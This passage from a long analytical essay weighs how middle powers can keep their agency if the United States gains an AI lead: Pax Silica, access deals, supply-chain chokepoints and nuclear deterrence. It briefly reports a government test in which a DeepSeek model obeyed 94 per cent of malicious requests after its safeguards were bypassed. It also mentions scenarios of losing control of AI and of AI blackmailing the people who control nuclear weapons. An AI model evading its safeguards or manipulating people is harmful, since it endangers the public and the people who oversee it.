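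Most of the benefits of joining Pax Silica have yet to arrive. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promises safer supply chains and new opportunities for European business. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found that members had not yet announced clear public-private partnerships, and recommended that they have some concrete investments to show by the first anniversary in December 2026. Neither describes any guarantee that members will get access to the best American models or help against an attack.

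Washington has also been asking for commitments on AI regulation. In June the State Department published a declaration under the same initiative in which nearly three dozen countries commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This seems to be the AI Opportunity Statement, for which ITIF counted 35 signatories. Governments that sign it can still regulate AI, but they have told Washington that they intend to put growth ahead of strict rules.

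The way the US describes the pact implies a case against digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the technology it relies on. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the State Department, which aims to reduce "coercive dependencies" and calls the pact "positive-sum". On this reasoning, relying on China is dangerous because Beijing might exploit it, while trusted partners can safely rely on one another and concentrate on what each does best. If Europe insisted on its own chips, cloud services and models, it would pay more for worse technology and divide the market that has to compete with China's.

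This is a good argument about efficiency, but it assumes that a friendly supplier will not coerce its customers. The EU signed Pax Silica in the same month that an American export-control order interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* notes that the EU had presented a plan for technological sovereignty only two weeks before news of its decision to join, and recalls France's description of the pact as colonisation. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the member states' ambassadors authorised the decision without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

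Pax Silica has some of the mechanisms of the entente that Amodei wants, but it is a weak substitute. Its members include monarchies as well as democracies, and it treats AI mainly as a matter of trade and supply. Amodei regards that approach as a basic mistake because he expects AI to become the main source of military power.

### Informed dependence

An ally that depends on a protector can at least understand what it is agreeing to, which Chatham House calls informed dependence. The ally should put the terms in a bilateral agreement that specifies what each side owes the other, what access the ally is guaranteed, how its data may be used and when either side may suspend the arrangement. It should also keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate the foreign systems, and maintain the ability to leave the arrangement.

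An agreement between Japan and the United States might promise Japan's cyberdefence agency each new American model within 30 days of its release to American agencies. It might let the United States suspend access only for listed reasons and after 90 days' notice, and let Japan keep a working copy of the last model it received. Japanese engineers would practise running that copy without American help. If relations soured, Japan would have three months to prepare and a slightly old model to fall back on, rather than possibly losing all access in an afternoon.

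Chatham House advises countries to use their assets, such as energy, location or access to their markets, when they align with another state. A country is usually in a better bargaining position before it has rebuilt its hospitals and power grid around someone else's software.

These measures protect allies best against a protector that is careless, distracted or mildly annoyed, because they give allies time and make a breach obvious. They would do much less against a protector with a decisive strategic advantage, because no court could compel it to honour an agreement. Chatham House acknowledges that alignment is "not a hedge" and calls it a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

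### Whether anyone would win

The physicist Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT studies AI safety, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety to go faster. An ally that had chosen the friendly side would then lose along with everyone else.

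Tegmark's alternative is to press ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to show in numbers that it could control the system, much as a jet engine maker has to show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. The United States and China could both adopt such rules without trusting each other, because each would have its own reasons for not wanting an uncontrollable AI. They could then push other countries to do the same.

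Aschenbrenner had already offered the main reply, that a large lead makes caution possible. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer and still be ahead, whereas a country two months ahead would not dare to. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race would discourage both companies and governments from taking precautions, and that Chinese laboratories already take fewer. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are evidence about misuse, though, and only weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

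Amodei also disputes that loss of control is the likely outcome. He considers it a real risk, but thinks arguments for its inevitability assume that AI models pursue a single goal, while actual models are much more varied and unpredictable. He believes humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

Aschenbrenner's reply works only if the leader has a long enough lead and is willing to use it to pause. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead as "at least several months" and hoped that tighter export controls could extend it to between one and two years. A six-month pause might use up most of the present lead. American companies are also racing one another, and a lead over China doesn't slow that race. An ally could help lengthen the lead by withholding equipment from China, but under any of these plans it would have little say in whether the leader then paused. It might reasonably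 make having a say a condition of its help.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether permanent dictatorship or loss of control over AI is more likely. Someone who fears dictatorship but expects AI to remain controllable has good reason to want the democracies to win, while someone who expects any winner to lose control of its AI has nothing to gain from one side winning rather than another.

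### If the protector's government changes

Even a controllable superintelligence would pass from one government to the next. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, published a response to Amodei that argued the entente would arm a United States that is already imperialist and aggressive. People who disagree with that judgement could still worry about who might govern the United States later.

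Amodei takes part of this seriously. He ranks democracies that compete at the frontier of AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors most likely to misuse powerful AI. He warns that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding, and compares a well-armed democracy to an immune system that might attack the body it protects. He would therefore prohibit domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, give courts and legislatures oversight of autonomous weapons, and require more people to agree before anyone could use a drone army.

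But most of these limits protect the superintelligent state's own citizens rather than its allies. Amodei, for example, would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons but accept their use against foreign adversaries. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies to correct themselves, which also protects allies less than citizens. American voters can remove a president who mistreats them, but Estonians can't vote in American elections and would have to hope that Americans cared enough to act for them. Whether the superintelligent state could bind itself more firmly is a separate question.

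In the earlier calculation, protection cut Estonia's risk of hostile domination by 15 percentage points. If there is a 40 per cent chance of an abusive government in Washington at some point, and living under its power would be half as bad as hostile domination, the expected harm is 20 per cent of the harm of domination. That is more than the 15 per cent that protection removes. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected harm falls to 5 per cent, and protection still looks worthwhile.

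An abusive American government with a decisive advantage could mistreat neutral countries as easily as allies. This gives defenders of protection a better argument than optimism about American politics. Estonia would face most of that danger whether or not it joined, so only the additional exposure should count against joining. That exposure would include American software in its power grid and skills its own forces had let lapse. An ally can reduce both risks by keeping its own staff and fallback systems, but it would give up some of the savings that made protection attractive.

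## The view that allies can keep bargaining power

A protector that can cut off an ally may still lose more than it gains by doing so. Suppose that the United States wants the Netherlands to stop repairing chipmaking machines in China, and threatens to withdraw American AI if it refuses. Withdrawal would hurt the Dutch far more than the Americans, but the United States would also lose something, such as sales or timely deliveries of Dutch machines. If that loss is greater than what the United States would gain from Dutch compliance, the Dutch have good reason to treat the threat as a bluff. An ally can therefore depend heavily on its protector and still refuse many of its requests.

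People who take this view mostly accept that no middle power will catch up with the United States on its own. They want allies to make sure that cutting them off would hurt the United States, so that fewer of its demands are worth enforcing. They disagree about whether allies should ever make threats.

### Davidson's plan

The boldest version is the Forethought plan mentioned earlier, which Tom Davidson first posted in May 2026 as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.) Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but thinks it unclear whether the United States or China would get there first, or which would win the industrial expansion that followed. While that remains unclear, the United States needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support.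 Davidson argues that the allies should provide these and insist on frontier access in return, which means permission and practical ability to use the most capable AI models. He wants allied companies to get the same terms as American ones, and allied armed forces to get comparable access.

This is the first of two stages. The second would build superintelligence to refuse to attack allies, as a back-up in case the allies lose their economic and military power anyway.

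Davidson hopes that access alone might keep middle powers economically relevant. AI creates value only when combined with things such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies might also hold down their prices. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to world output and all AI companies are American. If they kept 20 per cent and three-quarters of the rest arose abroad, other countries would gain $600 billion. If they kept 60 per cent and only half of the rest arose abroad, other countries would gain $200 billion. The lower figure becomes more likely as AI improves, because AGI would replace expert know-how and human labour. Factories and power supplies would keep their value for longer, which is one reason Davidson wants middle powers to build robots, batteries, solar panels and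 semiconductors.

To gain access to AI, Leicht would have middle powers offer AI companies sites for secure data centres. The companies might welcome these sites because having a base abroad would strengthen their position against their own government. Anthropic has already been in conflict with the American government, which declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow the use of its AI for mass surveillance. This barred Anthropic from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht called this in effect an attempt to derail, if not destroy, one of America's foremost technology companies.

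Davidson also recommends that allies adopt American AI heavily, so that AI companies would lose a lot of revenue in a cut-off. This is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Heavy adoption also increases the harm a cut-off would do to the ally, probably by more than it increases the companies' losses, and a company loses revenue only if it can't sell the same service to someone else. When computing power is scarce, a company that stopped serving Germany could sell the spare capacity to American customers almost at once.

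Another suggestion is for allied governments to invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. Owning shares doesn't entitle a government to a company's products, so it would have to negotiate the guarantee separately, and an export-control order could still override it.

### Why the plan needs China

These measures don't give Britain a way to respond if Washington still refuses access. Britain could protest, but it would probably keep supporting the United States because it would have no alternative. Davidson argues that middle powers must be willing to turn to China. If Beijing offered frontier access and Washington did not, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, and stop supporting the United States diplomatically and militarily. The United States would lose those supplies and face a stronger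 rival.

The plan depends on the option of turning to China, because no other part of it gives an ally another source of frontier AI. But this option would win an ally only slightly better terms than China was offering, since Washington would have no reason to offer more. A country that could live comfortably with Chinese AI might get a good deal from the Americans. Japan would regard reliance on China as a disaster, so its threat to switch would be believable only if American demands became almost intolerable. Taiwan and South Korea are in much the same position. This weakens the plan, because the countries with the most to sell to China are mostly those threatened most by it. The Netherlands is further away, but it relies on American forces to deter Russia.

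Turning to China could also make AI more dangerous. Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips would help China close the gap, which could make it harder for the United States to pause for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped it would. A reader of Davidson's first post worried that encouraging middle powers to play both sides "will just lead to chaos". A reader of a later version of the plan thought it pointless to increase the risk of uncontrolled superintelligence to give some nations a larger share of the future. Davidson acknowledges that a world with more strong powers could have more wars and more reckless competition. He also admits that threatening to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider, though he thinks this may change as they come to understand what powerful AI means for their security.

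Whether an ally could play the superpowers off against each other depends on what the superpowers want from AI. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), Leicht describes a world in which they treat it rather like oil and try to sell as much as possible. Middle powers could then bargain with both, much as India has done in recent years. If the superpowers treat AI as a weapon, they will share the best models only within a trusted circle. A middle power would then have to choose a patron and prove that it could guard secrets, and courting the other superpower would count against it. Allies would most need an AI umbrella in this second world, where the option of turning to China works worst.

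Washington may already be trying to close off the option. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Under the draft, countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover a project among American allies that has nothing to do with China.

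### Deals with AI companies

Leicht would prefer that allies bargain without involving China. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that America should remain the world's preferred partner despite recent turmoil, although he accepts that some middle powers will do well by dealing with both countries. He proposes that American allies make agreements with AI companies instead of technology deals with Washington.

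Leicht objects to government deals because disputes about other issues can spread into them. Britain and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal that covered data centres, among other things. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also makes podcasts, that the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations in December 2025. OpenAI later backed away from its part of the project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. This complicates Leicht's argument, since it shows that companies can change their minds too.

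Leicht prefers an arrangement he calls compute-for-access, in which a country helps an AI company build a large data centre quickly. The company gets computing power to serve its customers and in return promises access parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. The host's main offer is speed. Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal, but that four years per site would be too slow for companies to spread their computers around the world.

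The contract would also give the company a reason to lobby for its host country. If Washington proposed to restrict exports of a model, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia could point to the foreign data centres they would lose and ask for an exemption for allies. Leicht thinks a small incentive might be enough, because officials often grant narrow exemptions when someone present asks for them.

Tom Reed, the interviewer, doubted that companies could protect anyone once the government felt strongly, and pointed to the American order that had interrupted access to Anthropic's models that month. Leicht replied that access parity had survived, because Americans had lost access too. But according to Brookings, the order applied only to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check nationality in real time. A company that could check might have kept its American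 customers and dropped the rest, which is what access parity is supposed to prevent.

Leicht does not expect data centres alone to gain an ally access to the most sensitive models, such as those that governments use or that companies release only to selected defenders. For these, the ally's agencies and companies would have to meet shared security standards, which would inevitably cover ties to China. Britain could not easily satisfy an American inspector about those ties while cultivating China as a credible alternative supplier. An ally that followed Davidson's plan fully might therefore lose some of the access the plan was meant to protect.

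*Import Imperatives* sorts the risks of importing AI by severity. At the mild end, an exporter might raise its prices or offer worse models, and an ally can guard against that by making sure it can switch suppliers. A shortage of computing power is harder to deal with, because countries can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, and an exporter may give priority to its own training runs or domestic customers. Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several countries and building some at home. In case of a complete cut-off, he proposes secure domestic computers for national security work and a shared fallback model from a developer such as France's Mistral. The fallback would be worse than the American models, but government offices could keep working.

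All of these are hedges. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if the best models matter as much as some people expect, and if America is as unreliable as some allies fear, middle powers would be safe only with a frontier model of their own. He estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years, which is less than half a per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea a year. He doubts that any treasury would pay its share, since the project has no business case and the United States could obstruct it. He also doesn't think that allies could settle for a cheaper model that stayed four months behind. If the worry is what America could do with a few months' exclusive use of the best AI, a model that arrives after those months doesn't help.

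### Pooling industrial strength

Brookings proposes a more modest approach called modular sovereignty. Middle powers would keep buying American AI and using cheap Chinese models, but would jointly build enough capacity of their own that no single supplier could force them to obey. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Siyi Liu (2026) of Cambridge's Bennett School similarly recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

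The Brookings plan focuses on AI that controls machines, because American companies are less entrenched there than in office software. China is a strong competitor in this field, with 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, and allies would lose to it on price. Brookings therefore wants allies to specialise in places where buyers care who operates the system, such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. A grid operator, for example, may refuse a Chinese controller even if it is the cheapest.

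If Japanese and European companies built and maintained the controllers in Japan's power stations, American AI could warn of an attack without having unrestricted access to the controls. This would reduce the danger of letting a protector's software deep into an ally's critical systems.

Japan already has Noetra, a project with investment from 44 companies and organisations that is developing AI for robots and industry. Brookings suggests that Japan, South Korea and Europe build on it together. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the coalition's products, so that companies could borrow against guaranteed orders. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1% of that would be about twice the €10 billion in public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Early government orders of this kind helped Airbus grow. Gaia-X, a European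 cloud project, had little capital and nobody clearly responsible for a product, and it produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still disrupt it. These projects may also come too late. Noetra's model for robots is due around the 2030 fiscal year, and the first gigafactories will not open until about mid-2028. A coalition on that schedule could help allies a lot if American AI stays moderately ahead for a decade, but it would help much less if one state reached superintelligence in 2028.

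Brookings also rejects using supply chains as a weapon. It argues that the United States and its allied suppliers all have reason for restraint because they need each other. Threats would invite the confrontation that the coalition is meant to avoid. Still, mutual need restrains Washington only if Washington thinks a badly treated ally might withhold something it needs, so Brookings and Davidson differ largely on whether to state that possibility openly.

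### Four possible worlds

How much allies' bargaining power matters depends on how AI develops. In a Carnegie paper, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. If an open model can do 95 per cent of what a Japanese hospital needs, the premium is small and losing access to American AI is a nuisance. The premium is large if only the newest model can stop the newest attacks.

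The two variables give four worlds, which the Carnegie paper names "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

If AI progress is slow and the best models are worth only a little more than the rest, good models will be cheap and nobody will be able to withhold them easily. Countries will then gain by putting AI to work better than others do. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

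"Transform or Die" fits a world where progress is fast but cheap models keep up with the best ones. Access is still easy, but others may overtake a country that takes five years to reorganise its hospitals or retrain its workers. Supply-chain leverage would help little, because the obstacles would be domestic. A government would do better to make it easier for workers to change jobs and for factories to change their methods.

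When progress is slow and the premium is large, the leader has something worth rationing, and "Tiered Access" describes the likely result. Allies would want to be in the top tier. Leicht's proposals for data centres and shared security standards suit this scenario well, because allies would have time to build the data centres and to earn trust through the standards.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues imagine that huge amounts of computing power produce large gains, that companies learn to stop others from copying their models, and that the gap between American and Chinese AI grows rapidly. The United States would then have the motive and the ability to restrict its best systems. The best option for some middle powers may be to use a position in the AI supply chain to secure access, or to have some other tie that makes Washington reluctant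 to cut them off. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that one or a few countries control and others cannot quickly replace.

Chokepoint World is almost the only scenario in which an AI umbrella would deprive allies of their agency. In the other three, either attackers are less far ahead of what an ally can buy or build, or the ally has time to adjust. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the world may move from one scenario to another, and that fast progress and a large premium may well arrive together if both come from computing power. They therefore look for strategies that work in several scenarios, and conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

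Chatham House similarly urges countries with existing industrial strengths to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, which is easier for South Korea than for Portugal.

### What the chokepoints are worth

American AI depends on advanced chips, and the United States cannot yet make enough of them without its allies. The table gives rough shares for the mid-2020s. Its last column shows how long comparable projects have taken, as a guide to how long a replacement might take.

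| Stage | Who controls it | Pace of comparable projects |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns | ASML of the Netherlands, the only supplier | About 13 years from ASML's first prototypes to mass production of chips |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, about 90 per cent | Over four years from the announcement of TSMC's first Arizona factory to volume production |
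| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, about 80 per cent | About five years planned for a new Micron memory factory in Idaho |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography | Japanese companies, about 90 per cent | A year or two for South Korea to replace some simpler Japanese chemicals after 2019; longer for photoresist |

Each ally could do less alone than these shares suggest. Micron, which makes most of the remaining high-bandwidth memory, is American. ASML develops the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production about as easily as the Dutch could stop its exports. Brookings notes that American export rules already reach some foreign equipment that uses American technology. Most of ASML's EUV machines go to factories in Asia, so to deprive American companies of new AI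 chips, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan, even if its dispute were only with the United States.

An embargo would also act slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. If its computing power would otherwise double every year, and all the growth depended on allied supplies, a complete embargo would leave it with half as much as it expected after one year and an eighth after three. In a close race with China, Washington could hardly accept that loss. But if AI could improve itself mainly through better software, on chips already installed, the race might be over within months and the embargo would come too late. Davidson recognises this problem in the later version of his plan. He suggests that supply-chain leverage would become stronger after a software-only intelligence explosion, when the leader needed more hardware to keep growing, but allies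 would have to get through the explosion first.

Amadori and his co-authors estimate that superpowers could replace allied supplies within a few years, and the projects in the table support this for fabrication and memory. TSMC took less than five years to bring its Arizona factory into production, although it was copying its own methods with its own engineers, and an embargo would remove that help. EUV lithography looks much harder to replace. ASML spent more than a decade turning prototypes into reliable machines, and it relied on specialised suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss. A country that knew the approach worked could move faster than ASML did, and the United States already has part of the technology, but a few years still seems optimistic unless AI does much of the engineering.

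All the times in the table come from projects run by human engineers, and a state with superintelligence could probably shorten them considerably. It would still have to build factories, purify chemicals and test machines, and nobody knows how far AI could speed this up. Amadori and his co-authors are therefore too pessimistic about leverage over lithography today, but their estimate may be about right for the period that worries them. Allies would have the most leverage before the leader pulled away. Forethought agrees, and urges middle powers to press their demands constantly because they will have less to bargain with if they wait.

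### Whether a threat would work twice

Pressing demands also has a drawback, since the protector learns from a threat where it is vulnerable. Suppose a domestic substitute for Dutch lithography would cost the United States $100 billion, and a Dutch embargo would cost it $300 billion. Building the substitute makes financial sense only if the chance of an embargo is above one in three. Before any threat, American officials might put the chance at 5 per cent and do nothing. After one serious threat, they might put it at 50 per cent and start building. The Dutch would have won one concession, but they would lose their leverage some years later, when the substitute was ready.

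Governments are often slower than this. In 2010 China held back rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many weapons, during a dispute with Japan. This drew worldwide attention, yet fifteen years later the United States still relied on Chinese supplies. China restricted them in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October, and each time the United States made concessions in the truce that followed. South Korea reacted faster when Japan tightened controls on chipmaking chemicals in 2019, and soon found other sources for some of them. A threat can evidently work more than once if a substitute is slow and expensive to develop, which favours lithography as a source of bargaining power.

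But allies, unlike China, rely on American troops. Washington could respond to a Dutch embargo on lithography machines by imposing tariffs, withholding intelligence or reducing its support for Ukraine, instead of building the machines itself. Leicht sees no clever AI policy that would prevent this. Brookings expects that even a peaceful coalition might face conditions on exports of advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. An ally would therefore do best with leverage that Washington knew about without anyone having to mention it. That might deter petty demands, such as a change to food safety rules, but it would be less useful against demands that Washington regarded as vital to winning the race.

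Allies would be harder to punish if they acted together. *The Future's Not Set*, a Substack essay by guywj, discusses Judith Dada's proposal in The Economist to combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each chokepoint is fragile alone, but together they might persuade the United States to guarantee the allies access to its best AI. Washington could still pick off the members one by one, as a critic said of Amadori's coalition, and guywj sees the same weakness in Leicht's $500 billion project.

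South Korea would probably be the first target. The coalition would badly need its memory chips, but South Korea also has a nuclear-armed neighbour and hosts American troops. Washington could therefore offer it a generous private deal on AI while raising the question of whether the troops would stay.

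## The view that nuclear weapons would still limit the leading state

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not let its owner conquer a well-prepared nuclear state. His chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, uses the example of North Korea, which controls no chokepoint in the AI supply chain and has about 7 per cent of America's population. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Today nobody can safely invade North Korea, because it could destroy cities in return. If Fearon is right, no state could gain a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, and the allies' protector would be very powerful but not all-powerful.

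A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. States achieve this by hiding weapons at sea, moving them around on land and spreading them out. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy those cities without defeating the army, so it is still dangerous even if it loses every battle.

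Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid more if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than Americans care about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads and a much larger economy, but it has not been able to make him give up his weapons. Fearon therefore doubts that explosive growth from AI would give a leading state much military power over a nuclear rival.

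### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or stop almost all of them on the way. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose a rival had 100 such targets and AI gave the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per target, it would still have about a one in ten chance of missing at least one.

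The attacker also couldn't test its plan under real conditions. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day, but a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy trying to mislead the attacker. AI could run better simulations, but as Fearon observes, there would be no real strikes to check them against.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that shows why this uncertainty matters. Let π be the chance that a strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the other losses from attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is negligible, a 99 per cent chance of success would justify an attack for a prize worth about 1 per cent of D. At 90 per cent, the prize would have to be worth about 11 per cent of D. A leader who could not tell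 whether the chance was 99 or 90 per cent would therefore be unsure, by a factor of about ten, how large a prize would justify an attack. The paper assumes that nuclear logic would not apply to a race for AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and face no second strike, but Fearon disputes this assumption.

The defender also has cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, and randomise its movements, since no AI can predict a coin toss without detailed information about the coin. Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a successful disarming strike, because the other side can add decoys or stop relying on ordinary missiles. Russia, worried about American missile defences, is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

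Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He thinks such a country would have worse problems than losing its deterrent. He is probably right, but his argument covers attacks on the weapons much better than attacks on the people who control them.

### How AI could still weaken an arsenal

Many nuclear weapons are safe from attack only because nobody can find them. Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that militaries can now track mobile targets such as submarines and many missiles by combining AI with space-based sensors, drones and other technologies. If this tracking became reliable, it would remove much of the protection that Fearon counts on.

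An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a long contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. Superintelligent AI might detect faint traces of a submarine in large amounts of sensor data, but it could also help the hiding side produce convincing decoys and false signals. The essay concludes that any lead would be brief and hard to measure, and that AI would speed up and distort deterrence without eliminating it.

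In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are less sure than Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. They also consider cyberattacks on the systems that carry launch orders. A country that could do either might demand tribute from everyone else or annex much of the world. But they note that the weapons use old and simple technology, that hackers can't reach them directly, and that physics limits how much anyone can learn from a submarine's engine noise in churning seawater.

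Wealth might matter more than any one invention. A country whose economy grew several times faster than its rival's could buy thousands of sensors and interceptors and keep replacing them with better ones. The rival could respond cheaply with decoys, but some parts of a nuclear force take a long time to change. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, an attacker could discover a weakness in such submarines long before the defender could replace them. This is a serious problem for Fearon's argument, because the proposed countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time.

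The quickest countermeasures are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. The Soviet Union built a similar system, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. Deterrence might therefore survive superintelligence, but with a higher risk of accidental war, which would threaten allies too.

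### Britain and France

Among America's allies, Britain and France have the most to gain if Fearon is right. Even a protector with superintelligence could not invade them or threaten to destroy them without putting its own cities at risk. They could defend their existence without anyone's permission, which is one of the tests of agency. A threat does not need to be certain to work when a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, although Amadori and colleagues call deterrence by middle powers "exceedingly shaky".

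Britain and France have small arsenals, though, and Fearon's argument is strongest for large ones. Britain usually has one armed submarine at sea, and France has at least one, along with nuclear-armed aircraft. An attacker that could track submarines would need to find very few of them. Missile defence would also neutralise small arsenals first. If a defence stopped 95 per cent of incoming warheads, about 75 out of 1,500 Russian warheads would get through, but only about two out of 40 from a British submarine. If it stopped 99 per cent, about 15 Russian warheads would still get through, but there would be a two in three chance that none of the British ones did.

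A cyberattack on British communications would be less useful than it sounds, because each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

Britain is more exposed to American pressure than France is. France builds its own missiles, whereas Britain draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock that the United States maintains. A British prime minister can order a launch without American approval, but if Washington ended the cooperation, Britain could keep the missiles reliable for only a limited time. The British deterrent works better against Russia than it would in a long dispute with the United States.

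### Allies that rely on someone else's weapons

Japan, South Korea and Germany have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from countries like them. But he guesses that AI would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. That would make these allies harder to invade, but they would still need another country to protect them from nuclear threats by promising retaliation.

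Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals would help America's allies in one respect, by limiting what the United States could do. If Russia and China could still destroy American cities, the United States could not dictate to the whole world even with the best AI. It would still be competing with them, and it would still need Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese bases and diplomatic support.

The rival nuclear arsenals that would restrain the United States would also leave Japan doubting, as it has before, whether an American president would risk Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. A perfect missile defence would largely remove that doubt, because the president could defend Japan at little risk. But it would also remove the main restraint on American power, so a United States safe enough to be a fully reliable protector would no longer be vulnerable enough to need its allies.

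AI superiority would matter most in conflicts too small to justify a nuclear threat. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake for a nuclear threat to be believable. They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win such wars more easily and perhaps to start more of them. If China led in AI, American nuclear weapons might still deter an invasion of Japan's main islands but do little to protect a small outlying one.

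European allies are getting a second source of nuclear protection. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron changed French doctrine to involve other European countries more closely in France's nuclear strategy, an approach France calls forward deterrence. Finland's entry brought the number of participating countries to ten (RTL, *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée*, 2026). France has also temporarily stationed a nuclear-capable Rafale jet at a German air base near Cologne (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*, 2026).

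This gives Germany a partial alternative to the United States. But RTL notes that the plan creates no shared European control over launching nuclear weapons, so Germany would still depend on another government's decision. Marcuz explains in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* (2026) that France does not intend to replace the American nuclear umbrella either. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that the French offer will succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. A later French president might also reverse the offer, a danger reflected in the full title of *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), by Amélie Jaques-Apke and Lily Wojtowicz.

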